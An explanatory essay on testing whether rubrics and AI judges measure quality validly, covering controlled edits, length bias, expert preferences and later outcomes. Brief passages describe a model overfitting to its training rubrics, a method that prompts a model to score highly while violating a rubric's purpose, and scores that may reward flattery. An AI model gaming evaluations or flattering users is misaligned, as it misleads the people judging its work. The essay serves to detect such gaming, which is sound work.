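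The study provides little direct evidence that human readers prefer the originals. Li and colleagues chose papers they considered well written and expected a good judge to prefer them. As Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out, the evidence includes only 38 human judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred a model trained with the new rubrics to the untrained version by 16 to 2. In the other 20, on stories, the trained model won by 19 to 1. None of the 38 compared a model's text with an expert's original. A blind comparison of the two would show whether the standard rubrics had chosen the worse sections.

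### Changing one property at a time

A valid score should change when the quality it measures changes, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores from AI judges meet both conditions. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence.

The researchers started with sentences that the evidence supported, such as the claim that a method may improve performance in a particular river basin. Some edits made the claim too broad, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others made it too confident, for instance by deleting "may". A third group changed only the format, word order or formality.

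Three people checked the edits without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to matter, but the researchers could use only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. Some padding in an early batch, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. The annotators also disagreed about whether extra descriptive detail was harmless. A team that writes its own edits should therefore have people check them before using them to test anyone.

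The researchers set a cut-off for each judge's numerical grades so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the seven judges' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Deleting a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of meaningful edits. Llama 4 Scout, one of the two most stable judges, kept its verdict for 98% of harmless edits but changed it for only 9% of meaningful ones. A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would be perfectly stable but useless. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger models might do better.

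The same test works for a guideline that people apply. Take the earlier question about a $3,000 credit-card debt at 22% interest, and an answer that recommends paying it off and correctly puts the yearly interest at $660. The table compares the revised accuracy rule with the citation rule:

| Change to the answer | Correct accuracy score | Result under the citation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Fail |
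| Turn the paragraph into a list | 2 | Fail |
| Add three citations to general articles about debt | 2 | Pass |
| Change $660 to $500 | 1 | Fail |
| Misread the rate as 2.2% and recommend saving instead | 0 | Fail |

Under the citation rule, the verdict changes only once, after an edit that should not affect it. Different annotators should score different versions of an answer, because someone who sees more than one version may notice what changed and work out what is being tested.

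### Answers of known quality

Controlled edits test small differences. To test larger ones, a team can collect answers whose quality it knows from another source and check that the guideline ranks them correctly. Some good answers should be short and some bad ones long, so that a guideline that rewards length fails the test.

Li and colleagues tested their new rubrics on papers whose writing they had classified as high, medium or low quality. The human sections scored higher than GPT-5.6's by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively. The margin shrinks as the quality of the human writing falls, which suggests that the rubrics detect something about quality. But even the low-quality papers scored higher than the model. The researchers had designed the rubrics to score human writing above AI writing, so the rubrics may also reward signs of human authorship that are unrelated to quality.

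A guideline can also stop working once someone tries to score well on it. After one round of training with the new rubrics, Meta's model scored 11.0 on them, compared with 10 for the human originals. On a second set of rubrics, which targeted the model's remaining weaknesses, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0 after. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem by asking a language model to read the rubric and write an answer that scores highly while violating the rubric's purpose. Experts can do the same by hand with a finished guideline.

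It also helps to check how well length alone predicts the scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues had a program predict human votes between pairs of chatbot answers in a collection called MT-Bench, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. It was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People may have voted for longer answers because they were long or because they were better, and we can't tell which from the data. If length predicts a guideline's scores almost as well as a second annotator does, high agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they are judging anything besides length.

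### Experts' overall preferences

A guideline may score every dimension sensibly and still favour the wrong answer overall. To check for this, a team can ask experts who have never used the guideline which of two answers they would rather give to a user.

Suppose an expert prefers the higher-scoring answer in 78 of 100 pairs, and a second expert agrees with the first in 80. The guideline then predicts an expert's preference about as well as another expert does. If the scores matched the expert's choice in only 55 pairs, the team should read the other 45 and ask the experts what the scores missed. An answer could, for example, have covered every required point but made the one the user needed hard to find. The team should count tied scores separately, because a short scale can produce many of them.

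Roy, Pujari and colleagues check whether an AI judge predicts human preferences better with the rubric than without it. If it does not, the rubric may make the judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

Experts who choose between whole answers could mistake length for correctness, as the physicians who rated whole medical answers for Bologna and colleagues may have done. If the guideline and the experts disagree, the guideline is sometimes right. The reasons behind each choice matter more than the percentage of agreement, and the team can test those reasons with a controlled edit. If experts say they preferred an answer for its warning, the team can remove the warning and ask a new group to choose.

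### Later outcomes

For some dimensions, the team can check scores against what happens later. Suppose annotators score AI-written code changes for reliability, and the team records which changes programmers later have to undo. If programmers undo 5 of 100 high-scoring changes and 20 of 100 low-scoring ones, the score predicts something that matters. The difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 6 to 24, so 200 changes are enough to show a difference but not to measure it precisely.

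Checking scores against later results works only if people do not act on the scores first. A company that never uses low-scoring code will not learn whether that code would have failed. The company could ask programmers to review and use a random sample of code regardless of its scores, but a hospital could not do this with medical advice that looked dangerous.

The outcome also has to match the dimension. If users return more often after flattering answers, a score that predicts return visits may measure flattery. Profit over one month is mostly luck, so it would be a bad test of whether financial advice was sound. A better test would be whether users could correctly explain the risk of an investment after reading the answer.

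### Does the expert audit already secure validity?

A team could reasonably reply that its domain experts already dealt with validity in their audit, perhaps citing a content validity index as evidence. An expert would probably reject the citation rule at once, and the physicians in the Japanese project removed criteria that rewarded bad medical advice.

But an audit of the criteria can miss many of the faults described here, because they appear only in the scores. An expert could reasonably approve a criterion that requires correct spelling in an essay, without being able to tell from its wording that every AI essay would get full marks. Each item on the checklists for missing sections could also look sensible to the paper's author. Experts also audit the draft before the pilots, and the team then revises it to improve agreement, so the final rules may not be the ones the experts approved.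 The experts should at least review the finished guideline, together with some answers and their scores.

Involving experts more helps, but it does not remove the need for other checks. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 research questions that followed from their own papers and stated what a good follow-up paper would have to achieve. A language model turned their requirements into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task instructions. None of the 135 papers that AI agents wrote met every requirement.

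Each requirement is necessary, so a paper that fails one falls short of the scientist's standard, provided the AI grader is right. A paper that meets them all could still be trivial or contain a mistake nobody thought to list. Once agents start to pass, the scientists will have to read the successful papers and judge whether they are good.

### When experts agree and are wrong

A deeper objection to relying on experts is that a whole profession can be mistaken. For another benchmark, Li and colleagues used a catalogue of medical practices that doctors had adopted and that randomised trials later overturned. Before those trials, an expert panel could have approved a criterion that rewarded an AI system for recommending such a practice. Blind annotators would have applied it consistently, and outside physicians would have preferred the answers that scored well. Even the answers of known quality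 would have seemed to confirm the guideline if the same consensus had determined which ones were good.

This objection means that even high agreement among experts cannot replace evidence about what happens to patients, though it does not make a layperson's opinion a better standard. If the audit record states what each criterion is based on, the team can rank the AI systems with and without the criteria that rest only on professional opinion. If the ranking changes, readers need to know that it depends on what experts currently believe, and the team knows which criteria to check first when a new trial appears.
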